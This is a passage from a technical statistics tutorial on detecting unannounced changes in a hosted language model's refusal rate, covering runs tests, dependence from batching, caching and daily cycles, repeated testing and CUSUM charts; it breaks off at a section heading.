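The runs test also has difficulty detecting changes near the end of the series. If the fall from 90% to 86% came on day 26 instead of day 16, the expected *z* for runs of daily rates would drop from 2.1 to 0.8. A before-and-after comparison split at the correct date would still have an expected *z* of 3.7. Anyone relying on the runs test may therefore have to wait a week or two after a change for enough new points.

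Brief excursions barely change the number of runs. Three consecutive days far below the median of a 30-day series give an expected *z* of only 0.4, whether the model refuses 80% of harmful requests on those days or none of them. A change in spread alone leaves the marks in random order, so the test can't detect it.

### Testing for a change in spread

The usual way to detect a change in spread with a runs test is to replace each daily rate with its absolute deviation, which is its distance from the median. Days with refusal rates of 85% and 95% are both 5 points from a median of 90%. The monitor then finds the median of these distances, marks each day as above or below it, and counts runs. If the spread has grown, small distances cluster early in the series and large ones later, so the number of runs falls. Levene's test, a standard way to compare the spread of several groups, also uses absolute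 deviations.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests for 15 days. From day 16, each day's probes all go to one of two servers, picked at random, with refusal rates of 85% and 95%. The expected *z* is close to zero for runs of the daily rates. It is about 2.6 for runs of the absolute deviations, because about 84% of the days before the change fall below the median absolute deviation, compared with 16% of the days after it.

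This is a favourable case, since nearly every later day is far from 90%. If the daily rates stay bell-shaped but their standard deviation doubles, the expected *z* is only about 0.5, because many later days still fall near the middle by chance. Comparing the average absolute deviation before and after a known date gives an expected *z* of about 2.3 for the same doubling. The remedy lets the runs test detect changes in spread, but the test is still weak at detecting modest changes.

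If the level has also moved, the monitor should measure each day's distance from the median of its own part of the series. Otherwise the shift in level can lengthen some distances and look like a change in spread.

### Comparing an old batch with a new one

The two-sample form of the test, which Wald and Wolfowitz introduced in 1940, suits a monitor that has no daily series, only two batches of graded answers, such as one from March and another from June. The monitor pools the grades, sorts them, and counts the runs of batch labels. In the formulas, *n*₁ and *n*₂ now stand for the batch sizes. The test is again one-sided because any difference between the batches tends to reduce the number of runs.

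Holcombe (2025), in *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*, gives two small examples with five values in one group and four in the other. In the first, both groups come from the same distribution, and the group labels, sorted by value, form six runs, which is unremarkable. In the second, the centres of the groups are far apart, and the labels form only two runs. Only 2 of the 126 possible orders (1.6%) have so few runs, so the test signals at the 5% level. Three runs would not be enough, since 7.1% of the orders have three or fewer. With groups this small, the test can signal at that level only if the groups do not overlap.

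The test's main attraction is that, given enough data, it will detect any kind of difference between two continuous distributions. For example, if a new version of a model gave very mild answers to half of the probes and very harmful answers to the rest, its average grade might not change, but the labels would still bunch together. *Stopping criterion* cites a 1997 study that found the runs test more powerful than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another general comparison of distributions, when two groups differ a lot in spread but little in location.

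The price is low power against any particular difference. Bradley illustrates this with measurements from two treatments:

| Treatment | Measurements |
|---|---|
| X | 5, 14, 23, 61, 114, 125, 131 |
| Y | 47, 55, 64, 66, 71 |

X is clearly more spread out than Y, but the runs test gives only weak evidence of this. The sorted labels form five runs, and random order would give five or fewer about 20% of the time. Comparing each value's distance from its own group's median works much better here. Six of the seven X values are further from the X median than any Y value is from the Y median, and a test on the ranks of these distances gives a probability of about 2%.

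The relation derived above for single answers also holds approximately for a difference in average grade. If 100 old grades and 100 new ones are both normally distributed, and the new average is half a standard deviation lower, the expected *z* is about 3.5 for a direct comparison of the averages and a little under 0.9 for the runs test.

Bradley reviews three studies that compared the power of several such tests, including the Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. The runs test had the least power in all three studies. With five or fewer values in each group, it did nearly as well as the standard *t*-test for a difference in averages. As the groups grow, its efficiency relative to the *t*-test falls to zero, so it needs a larger and larger multiple of the data to match the *t*-test.

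*A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (Bhattacharya, 2015) describes the same limit in terms of how small a difference can be detected. As the total sample *n* grows, standard tests can detect differences that shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the runs test has no power against them. *Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs* (Bhattacharya, 2015) shows that for a related test, which counts how often an observation's nearest neighbours come from the other group, the detection threshold is proportional to 1/*n*^(1/4) in data with up to eight dimensions. With 10,000 observations, 1/√*n* is 0.01 and 1/*n*^(1/4) is 0.1. The threshold for the runs test on single answers is also proportional to 1/*n*^(1/4), because its *z* depends on √*n* × *d*².

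Some of these related tests can handle several grades at once. If a judge scores every answer for harm, flattery and escalation, the answers have no single order from lowest to highest. Friedman and Rafsky instead treated each answer as a point in space, joined all the points with the shortest network of links that has no loops, and counted the links between points from different batches. With only one grade per answer, the network is a line through the sorted values, and the count is the number of runs minus one.

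Ties limit the test's use on graded answers. If the judge grades harm from 1 to 5, hundreds of answers share each grade, and the number of runs depends on how the analyst orders the tied answers. In a DescTools example with five values in each group, just two values occur in both groups, yet the count is seven or nine runs depending on the order. When there are only a few ties, Bradley's cautious solution is to use the order least favourable to a signal. For whole-number grades, the monitor should choose a test designed for ties, such as a version of Mann–Whitney that corrects for them.

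The other problem is unequal batches. If a monitor compares 50 new grades with an archive of 3,000, nearly every new grade will have old ones on both sides whether or not the model has changed, so the number of runs will be close to its maximum of 101. Bradley notes that the test is no longer guaranteed to eventually find a difference when one group keeps growing relative to the other.

When both batches contain answers to the same probes, the monitor can subtract each probe's old grade from its new one instead of using the two-sample form. Some probes get harsher grades than others under every version of the model. Subtraction removes that variation, whereas pooling and sorting the grades would leave it in as noise.

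## When successive measurements are not independent

The runs test's probabilities are correct only if an unchanged model produces high and low days in random order. *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* writes this assumption as independence, meaning that the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members. Every day must also have the same chance of falling above the centre line. A hosted model may not meet either condition, and the test can then signal a change even though the provider has made none.

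### Randomness, dependence and a moving level

Randomness in a language model's answers does not invalidate the test. If the model's probability of refusing each probe stays the same from day to day, and each answer is sampled independently, the daily totals vary but remain independent, as in the running example.

Dependence between measurements invalidates the test. For example, a monitor's probes might all go to one server for several days and then to another with a slightly different refusal rate. Days with high refusal rates would then cluster together, as would days with low rates, which would lower the number of runs.

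The refusal rate may also follow a regular cycle. If a busy provider's model refused slightly less often on weekdays than at weekends, each answer could still be an independent draw, but the days would no longer be interchangeable. This cycle would be a finding for someone who wants to know how safe the model is on a Saturday, but a nuisance for someone looking for unannounced updates. The runs test cannot distinguish between a cycle, a slow change of servers and an update.

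*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that statistical guarantees for deployed models have to hold even when observations depend on one another. Xie finds it hard to justify assuming that all orders of the data are equally likely, because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, and tools create feedback loops. A monitor that sends fixed probes in new conversations avoids most of these problems. It can reintroduce dependence if the probes it sends one day depend on the previous day's result, for example if it adds borderline probes after a low result. Otherwise, the main source of dependence is the provider's serving system.

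### How correlation produces false alarms

Let *r* be the correlation between each measurement and the next. If the measurements are normally distributed, two neighbours fall on opposite sides of the median with probability

arccos(*r*) / π.

With no correlation this is one half. With *r* = 0.2 it is 1.369 / 3.142, or 0.436.

A series of 100 points has 99 pairs of neighbours. With *r* = 0.2, each pair has a 0.436 chance of falling on opposite sides of the median, so the line should cross it about 99 × 0.436 = 43 times. Taking the median from the same series adds about half a crossing, and there is always one more run than there are crossings, so the series will have 44 or 45 runs on average. Random order would give an average of 51, with a standard deviation of 5, and a one-sided test at the 5% level signals a change at 42 runs or fewer. The correlation hardly changes the standard deviation,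 so this limit is less than half a standard deviation below the new average, and the test will wrongly signal a change in about a third of unchanged series.

The same calculation gives these approximate false alarm rates for other cases. The 30-point test signals at 11 runs or fewer.

| Correlation between neighbours | False alarms, 30 points | False alarms, 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% |
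| 0.1 | 9% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 93% |

The last row matches an example in *runs.test*, a page from the manual for the statistics package lawstat. The example applies the runs test to 100 simulated values with a correlation of 0.5 and no shift in level. The test will nearly always reject random order, which is correct because the values are correlated, but the rejection is not evidence of a shift.

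Longer series make the problem worse. The number of missing runs grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation grows only with √*n*, so with enough points even a tiny correlation will trigger the test. In a before-and-after comparison at a date fixed in advance, the false alarm rate does not keep rising with the length of the series. If the correlation between successive days is *r* = 0.2 and fades over the following days, it multiplies the variance of a long average by (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*), which is 1.5. A nominal 5% test that ignores this gives false alarms about 9% of the time.

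Negative correlation, where high days tend to follow low ones, raises the number of runs, so a test for too few runs gives fewer false alarms but also misses more real shifts.

### Larger samples raise the correlation

Sampling noise is independent from day to day, so it dilutes any correlation in the underlying refusal rate. Let *V* be the variance of that underlying rate over time, ρ its correlation from one day to the next, and *S* the variance from sampling. The correlation in the measured rates is then

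*r* = ρ × *V* / (*V* + *S*).

Collecting more answers per day reduces *S* but does not change *V*, so *r* rises towards ρ. Suppose the underlying refusal rate averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring days. The table shows how the number of answers per day then affects a 30-day runs test.

| Answers per day | Sampling variance (squared points) | Correlation between days | False alarms |
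|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.0 | 0.04 | 6% |
| 200 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.42 | about 40% |

A monitor that uses more probes will therefore get more alarms about small movements that have nothing to do with updates. These movements are real, and a smaller sample would only have hidden them, but the monitor should not expect the test's false alarm rate to stay at 5%.

### Does performance follow the clock?

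The most detailed published test for such cycles measured physics performance rather than refusals. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same prompt, a multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs, to a pinned version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours. They ran the test at temperature 1 from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, based on how many of the four options it judged correctly. The mean score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

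The scores showed no trend over the three months. Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies, and found six peaks above their significance threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to these cycles, and suggest that providers may serve worse answers at busy times, for instance by sending requests to compressed models.

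The effect is smaller when calculated from the published numbers. A sine wave with amplitude *A* has a variance of *A*²/2. The six amplitudes lie between 0.0144 and 0.0165, so their combined variance is about 0.0007. The sampling variance of an average of ten answers is 0.260² / 10, or about 0.0068. By this calculation, the cycles account for roughly 10% of the variance. The 20.3% figure appears to come from adding the squared amplitudes without halving them. Alternatively, the share may be right and the amplitudes too small, since some software defines the power of a wave as half its squared amplitude.

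Both figures also include noise, because purely random data have some power at every frequency. With the study's settings and 175 points in each segment analysed, noise of this size would give an average power of at least 3 × 0.0069 / 175, or 0.00012, at each frequency. The reported peaks are between 0.00021 and 0.00027, so noise alone would be expected to produce about half their height.

The significance threshold is another weakness. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and set the threshold for each frequency at the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. This controls false alarms at one frequency, but they tested about 88. Noise alone would push about four of them over the threshold on average. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in roughly a quarter of random series.

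The match with a daily rhythm is also loose. There is no peak at 24 hours, which the study attributes to a daily rhythm that changes over the week and would produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours instead. The 21-hour peak fits, but the other is at 30.9 hours rather than 28. For the peak at 9.6 hours, the study predicts periods of 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but its own formula gives 11.2 and 12.9 hours.

Dividing the summed power of the peaks by 20.3% gives a total variance of about 0.0069 for the averages, hardly more than sampling noise alone would produce. With about 700 averages, this total is uncertain by around 0.0004, so the data do not rule out cycles of the published size, but are only weak evidence for them.

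Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same pinned version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025, using the probabilities it assigned to its first output token, and detected no change. This makes an update during the physics study unlikely. The result is weaker evidence against cycles, because their method compares neighbouring windows of 24 hourly samples, and a daily cycle looks the same in every window.

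Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, had GPT-4.1 carry out a particle-physics analysis repeatedly over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but the quality of the analyses was fairly stable. More runs failed on Monday and Wednesday, which the researchers regard as normal variation. With about 16 runs in each comparison, the study could have detected only a large effect. Server load seems to vary over the week, but nobody has shown convincingly that the quality of the answers varies with it.

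If the published amplitudes are right, the cycles would matter more if each measurement averaged more answers. With ten answers every three hours, the cycles would give neighbouring averages a correlation of about 0.04, and a runs test on the whole series would signal about 17% of the time. With 100 answers each time, the correlation would be 0.22 and the test would signal about 98% of the time. Averaging each day's eight evenly spaced measurements would cancel most of the shorter cycles.

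### Batching and server load

Server load affects answers in one known way. Providers process many users' requests in batches to use their chips efficiently, and the batch size can slightly alter the results for each request.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The way a model's kernels, the programs that run its calculations on the chip, group their additions depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. A server that received the same set of requests again would produce the same results, but a user can't control which other requests arrive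 at the same time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

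LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies a cache that stores earlier calculations for reuse as another influence besides batch size. According to *Detent* (2026), the cache and the scheduler affect how the server divides a request's tokens between reading the prompt and writing the answer, which can also change the rounding.

A hosted model probably has these variations. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, a workload took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that people use deterministic methods mostly for debugging and verification, and suggests the loss of speed may be why. *Detent*, published in November 2026, presents a method intended to run at nearly normal speed, so this may change.

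For a chart of refusals, what matters is how often the rounding turns a refusal into compliance or the reverse. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared three small open models' answers to the same prompts in different batch conditions, at temperature zero. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of the safety labels changed. Kadadekar read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour; most of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%. At that rate, a monitor that sends 200 probes a day would record about one such flip every three days.

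Some models are more sensitive. In a second experiment with 15 models, the rate ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%, based on automatic scoring alone. The flips went in both directions, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so they would partly cancel in a daily total.

To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed earlier. With standard kernels, 22 labels changed again, but none did with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that the rounding caused these changes, though only for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on one type of chip.

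A further experiment varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect on safety. It could detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, so it might have missed an effect as large as the four-point fall in the running example. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards compliance. This imbalance is worrying, but Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

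Batching is therefore a source of variation in refusals, but probably a small one next to ordinary random sampling. It creates correlation between days only if the load follows a pattern. If the load varied at random, batching would add only harmless noise. But if batches are large on busy weekdays and small on quiet weekends, borderline probes may be refused slightly more often on some days than on others.

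### Caching, routing and outages

Caching can also affect which server answers a request. Diefenbacher and colleagues explain that requests to OpenAI's models automatically go to the same server if they begin with the same text, so that the server can reuse earlier work. A monitor that starts all 200 probes with the same system prompt may therefore send most of them to one machine. Chauvin and colleagues note that successive requests are likely to reach different chips if they don't share opening text.

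Suppose the refusal rates of a provider's servers differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible given the gaps of up to about 3 points that Kaplan measured between servers running the same model. These differences average out if the probes spread over many servers. But if all of one day's probes go to a single server, the between-server variance of 4 is added to the day's sampling variance of 4.5, and the standard error of the daily rate rises from 2.1 points to 2.9.

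If the probes go to a new server chosen at random each day, the runs test keeps its false alarm rate, but binomial control limits are too narrow. If the probes return to the same server for a week, results from neighbouring days become correlated and the runs test becomes unreliable too.

A monitor can reduce this dependence by varying the first few words of each request so that the requests no longer share a beginning. This changes the probes slightly, which might affect the answers, so the monitor should use the same set of openings throughout the series.

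It would be worse if a provider stored complete answers to probes and returned them the next day, because the monitor would receive copies instead of new measurements. The refusal rate would look very steady, and a change in the model would not appear until the stored answers expired. Identical long answers on several days at a temperature of 1 would be a strong sign of caching.

Outages and faults can affect several days in a row. If a provider's servers fail from Tuesday to Thursday and a backup system answers instead, three neighbouring points will shift together. One such episode hardly changes the number of runs, but frequent episodes will make neighbouring days alike. The fault may also be on the monitor's side. A network problem that cuts answers short could cause the judge to misclassify them until the problem is fixed, and every endpoint the monitor tracks would appear to change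 at once.

### Checking a series for dependence

A lag plot shows each measurement against the one before it. According to NIST's *Lag Plot*, random data show no identifiable structure. If high values tend to follow high values, the points slope upwards. NIST's sample plot shows a clear straight line, so the data are strongly non-random.

The correlations that distort a runs test are usually too weak to detect in a short baseline. In a random series, the measured correlation between neighbours varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.18 for 30 days and 0.10 for 100. Detecting a true correlation of 0.2 reliably would take about 200 days. A month of baseline data can therefore show no clear correlation on a lag plot even if correlation has raised the test's false alarm rate from 5% to 16%.

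The null test, which runs two copies of the probe set each day, is a more sensitive check. Sampling noise is independent between the copies, so the covariance between their daily rates estimates *V*, the variance of the underlying refusal rate. With 200 answers per copy, 30 days of data can reliably detect variation in the underlying rate with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the covariance is close to zero, there is little shared variation that could carry over from one day to the next. The check doubles the number of requests, so it suits the baseline period better than the whole series.

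The monitor has to make these checks on data with no suspected change, because a shift also creates correlation. In the running example, the answers are independent, but the fall from 90% to 86% gives neighbouring days a correlation of about 0.4 across the whole month. Adjusting the runs test for this correlation would hide the change it was meant to detect.

If no clean baseline exists, the monitor can subtract the average before the suspected change from the earlier days' measurements and the average after it from the later ones, then examine the residuals (the parts of the measurements that these averages leave unexplained). NIST's *How can I assess whether the random errors are independent* recommends a lag plot, which plots each residual against the next, and warns that dependent errors also bias the estimate of the noise. But removing a step at the date that best fits the data also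 removes some real correlation, so the residuals tend to look more independent than they are.

### Choosing when to send the probes

The easiest way to deal with a daily cycle is to schedule the measurements well. Suppose the refusal rate rises 2 percentage points above its average and falls 2 points below it every 24 hours.

If the monitor sends all its probes at the same hour each day, the cycle shifts every reading by the same amount and so creates no correlation. But the chart then describes the model only at that hour, and its level can differ from the daily average by up to 2 points. Spreading the probes evenly over 24 hours cancels the cycle and also gives the right average, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

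A third option is to send the probes in a single burst at a random hour each day. This turns the cycle into independent noise, so the runs test remains valid, but the noise adds 2 to the day's variance and raises the standard error from 2.1 points to 2.5. Giving each probe its own random time is better, because the effects of the cycle then largely average out within the day.

None of these schedules removes a weekly cycle, but with daily points the cycle affects the runs test less than one might expect. If the refusal rate fell by 4 points every weekend, the same drop as in the running example, the correlation between neighbouring days would be only about 0.13, because the level changes twice a week and sampling noise weakens the remaining correlation. The test would then give false alarms about one time in ten.

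Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data over a full week or a multiple of one. A monitor can do this by plotting one average per week, which removes the weekly cycle completely but leaves very few points. With three weeks above the median and three below, the smallest possible number of runs is two, which happens by chance 10% of the time. The runs test needs at least eight weeks of data before any result can pass the 5% threshold, which is a long wait for a safety measurement.

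### Adjusting the analysis

To keep daily points on the chart, an analyst can estimate the weekly cycle and subtract it. The simplest estimate is the average difference between weekdays and weekends. With four weeks of baseline data at 200 answers a day, this difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A separate average for each day of the week would capture more complicated patterns, but each average would use only four days of data and have a standard error of about 1.1 points. An error in one of these averages would repeat every week and create a small artificial cycle.

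The monitor then counts runs in the residuals. *Extension of Wald-Wolfowitz Runs Test for Regression Validity Testing* (2025), for example, fits a cubic curve and a straight line to the same data. The cubic curve's residuals form 13 runs above and below zero, which is consistent with random order. The straight line's residuals form only three runs, which would happen by chance about once in 8,400 series, so the straight line is clearly the wrong model. In a refusal series, too few runs after subtracting the weekly cycle suggest that something besides that cycle is affecting the rate.

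The fitted model must not be flexible enough to follow a real change. A smooth curve fitted to the whole month can absorb a fall from 90% to 86% after the baseline period, and its residuals might then look random. A weekday average estimated from the baseline avoids this problem. For the same reason, a monitor meant to detect gradual drift should not subtract a trend.

If the dependence has no regular pattern, the monitor can set a stricter limit. With a known correlation of 0.2, an unchanged 30-day series has about 14 runs on average instead of 16, and the limit for a 5% test drops from 11 runs to nine. In the running example, this would reduce the chance of detecting the fall from 64% to roughly 50%. However, the monitor needs to know the correlation, and a month of data is too little to estimate it well enough to set a reliable limit.

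Block permutation does not require estimating a correlation. The monitor divides the series into blocks of neighbouring days, shuffles the blocks while keeping the order within each one, and recounts the runs around the median. It repeats this thousands of times, and the test signals a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffled series have as few runs as the original. Dependence within a block affects the original and shuffled series alike, so it no longer causes a false alarm.

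In block permutation, the blocks have to be longer than the dependence lasts, but there must be enough of them to produce many different orders. Shuffling 30 days in ten blocks of three keeps 20 of the 29 pairs of neighbouring days together, so it removes only part of the problem. Whole weeks preserve a weekly cycle, but four weeks can be arranged in only 24 ways. If a change came exactly halfway, eight of those 24 orders would keep the two earlier weeks together and the two later weeks together, so the test could not signal the change. With eight weeks, that share falls to 2.9%. Block permutation with whole weeks therefore takes as long to give a useful answer as a chart of weekly averages.

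### Using a control endpoint

A control endpoint is a second model that receives the same probes at the same times. If the two refusal rates fall together, the cause is probably something the models share, such as the monitor's network, its judge or the load on the provider's servers. Kirgis and colleagues used a second OpenAI endpoint as a control when they compared GPT-5's behaviour in August and October 2025.

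The choice of control determines which disturbances the monitor can detect. A pinned model from the same provider is the most useful, because it may share servers and daily load with the endpoint under test. But the provider might update a safety filter for both models at once, and the monitor could then dismiss a real change as a shared disturbance. Such updates would not affect an open-weight model on the monitor's own computer. That control can reveal faults in the judge or the monitor's software, but not in the provider's servers.

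Subtracting the control's refusal rate from the monitored endpoint's each day, and counting runs in the differences, removes any variation that affects both endpoints equally. It also adds the control's sampling noise, which raises the standard error from 2.1 points to 3.0 if both models refuse 90% of 200 probes. In that case, subtraction reduces the total noise only if the shared variation has a standard deviation above 2.1 points. The running example has no shared variation, so subtraction would lower the chance of detection from 64% to about a third.

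Most monitors would therefore do better to plot the two series separately. The main series keeps its full sensitivity, and the control helps interpret an alarm. If the main series drops by 4 points and the control stays level over the same two weeks, a shared cycle or outage becomes an unlikely explanation. The comparison still can't distinguish an update from a fault that affects only one model's servers.

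## Testing every day without drowning in false alarms

Most of the false alarm rates above apply to testing a series once, at a length chosen in advance. A monitor for silent changes repeats the test each day as new answers come in, and acts on the first signal. Used this way, a test with a nominal 5% error rate has far more than a 5% chance of eventually raising a false alarm.

### Why a 5% test does not stay at 5%

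Suppose a monitor knows a model's old refusal rate and tests every evening whether the average since then differs from it. If the model hasn't changed, each test, taken alone, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the average shifts a little as new answers arrive, and the monitor stops the first time the average is too far from the old rate, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises with every test.

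*Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives figures that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969 for equally spaced looks. The error rate reaches 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The rate after five looks is lower than the 22.6% for five independent tests because each look reuses all the earlier data, so a test that gave no signal on Monday will probably give none on Tuesday. But with no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain eventually.

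The runs test has the same problem. With a frozen centre line, each new day either adds a crossing or doesn't, so the number of crossings is a running total that wanders in the same way.

Medical researchers who test their data repeatedly use a stricter threshold for each test. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case where testing ten times raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% for each test brings it back to 5%. Other methods start with a strict threshold and relax it over time. With three tests, the O'Brien–Fleming method requires a *z* of 3.47, then 2.45, then 2.00.

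These methods need a planned end, so they would suit a monitor that watches an endpoint for 30 days after an announced release, but not an open-ended search for unannounced changes.

### Average run length

Xie argues that deployed language models need monitoring designed for a continuous stream of data. Xie proposes scoring each interaction, for example by whether the model refused, and raising an alarm the first time some statistic of the scores so far exceeds a threshold. After an alarm, any earlier guarantee about the model's behaviour may have to be suspended and rebuilt. The article is a short position piece without data and leaves the choice of statistic and threshold to the user.

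That choice is usually based on the average run length, the expected number of points until a rule signals. If a rule tests each point separately, with a false alarm probability of α each time, its average run length on an unchanged process is 1/α. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen calculate this as 1/0.0027, or 370 points, for three-sigma control limits. A good rule has a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a change, but a stricter threshold lengthens both.

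The Anhøj rules have no known formula for the wait before a false alarm. Their limits adapt as the series grows, and when Anhøj tried to simulate the wait, the simulations never ended. An older rule, which signals after eight points in a row on the same side of the line, is much easier to analyse.

Let *p* be the probability that a day falls below the line, and let *W*ₕ be the expected wait for *h* such days in a row. The monitor first has to wait for *h* − 1 in a row, and then needs one more day below the line. With probability 1 − *p* that day falls above it and the count starts again. Therefore

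*W*ₕ = *W*ₕ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*ₕ,

which rearranges to *W*ₕ = (*W*ₕ₋₁ + 1)/*p*. Applying this repeatedly gives

*W*ₕ = 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + … + 1/*p*ʰ = (1 − *p*ʰ) / [(1 − *p*)*p*ʰ].

Cut the Knot's *Waiting for Multiple Heads* reaches the same sum for three heads in a row with a biased coin.

If the model is unchanged and the frozen median is correct, *p* is one half. The first point always starts a run, whichever side of the median it falls on, and then seven more have to match it. The expected wait for a false alarm is therefore 1 + *W*₇ = 1 + 254 = 255 points, or 2⁸ − 1. *Application of Smirnov Words to Waiting Time Distributions of Runs* (2015) covers the general problem, with any number of possible outcomes and unequal probabilities.

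After a fall of one standard error, 84% of days are below the line and the expected wait for a signal is about 19 days. After a fall of two standard errors, the wait is about nine days. Even the largest change takes at least eight days to produce a signal. In the running example, where the refusal rate falls from 90% to 86%, the wait is about 10 days.

The 255-day wait is an average, and about 9% of unchanged series give a false alarm within the first 30 days. If the frozen line is slightly off, so that 60% of days fall on one side, the expected wait for a false alarm drops to 138 days.

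### Fifty metrics at once

A monitor usually tracks more than one metric. Testing five topics with harmful and harmless probes, each with reasoning on and off, produces 20 series for one endpoint. If a monitor tracks 50 independent daily metrics, and each gives a false alarm every 255 days on average, the monitor will give one about every five days. No false alarm can come before day eight, but there is a 32% chance of at least one on that day.

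If the metrics are correlated, perhaps because they share a judge, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but the alarms tend to arrive together. Someone who sees six charts signal in the same week may take this as strong evidence of a change, when all six reflect a single disturbance.

Requiring a longer run reduces false alarms. With a rule of 14 in a row, the expected wait for a false alarm is 16,383 days for one metric, or about 328 days for 50. But detection becomes much slower. The expected time to detect the change in the running example rises from 10 days to 19, and for a shift of one standard error it rises from 19 days to about 65.

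Adding more rules to each chart increases false alarms. A chart that uses both three-sigma limits and the eight-in-a-row rule gives a false alarm roughly every 150 points, because the combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the two rules' separate rates.

### The cumulative sum chart

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It combines each day's distance from the line, which a run rule does not use, with the readings from earlier days, which a control limit does not use. In *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, Bourazas (2026) builds the chart up from a plain running total of each reading's deviation from its expected value.

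The plain total is a poor alarm because it wanders further from zero over time even when nothing has changed. The CUSUM subtracts a fixed allowance from every deviation, so the total tends to shrink unless there has been a real shift. It also resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long good period can't offset a later decline. The chart signals when the total reaches a threshold.

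The best allowance is half the shift that the monitor most wants to detect. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof that, with this choice, no other chart with the same average run length before a change detects that shift sooner. In the running example, expected refusals fall from 180 a day to 172, so the allowance is four refusals and the rule is

new total = max(0, old total + 176 − today's refusals).

In the series of 26 invented days charted earlier, the total never goes above 2 in the first 15 days. It then rises quickly:

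| Day | Refusals | 176 minus refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 184 | −8 | 0 |
| 15 | 181 | −5 | 0 |
| 16 | 173 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 168 | 8 | 11 |
| 18 | 176 | 0 | 11 |
| 19 | 171 | 5 | 16 |

With a threshold of 13, the CUSUM signals on day 19, the fourth day after the change. The rule of eight in a row below the line signals on day 23. This is typical, since the expected delay is about four days for the CUSUM and 10 for the run rule. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, about one every two years at this threshold, while the run rule would nominally give one every 510 days. To detect rises in refusals as well, the monitor needs a second total that adds up days above 184.

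The chart also gives an estimate of when the change began, usually the day after the total was last zero. Here that is day 16, which is correct. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, estimates the new level by subtracting the average daily rise in the total from the reference value. Here that gives 176 − 16/4 = 172 refusals, which happens to be exactly right. The estimate will often exaggerate the change, though, because the chart signals sooner when chance makes the fall look larger.

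The same chapter gives average run lengths for three-sigma limits and for a two-sided CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The table also includes values for the eight-in-a-row rule, calculated from the formula above. For daily refusal rates, the standard deviation is the standard error of one day's rate.

| Shift in standard deviations | Three-sigma limits | Eight in a row | CUSUM |
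|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 255 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 59 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 19 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects shifts faster than the run rule in every row. Control limits are faster than the CUSUM only for very large shifts, so many factories use a CUSUM and a control chart together.

The advantage grows with the number of metrics, because the time between false alarms increases exponentially with the threshold while the delay increases only linearly. Raising the threshold from 13 to 23 keeps false alarms to about one every two years across all 50 metrics. The expected delay in the running example is then just over six days, compared with 19 days for a rule of 14 in a row.

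After an alarm, the monitor can restart the total at half the threshold instead of zero, in case the cause is still there. For the CUSUM in the table, this cuts the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.4, but it cuts the time to a false alarm only from 465 points to 430.

### What can go wrong with a CUSUM

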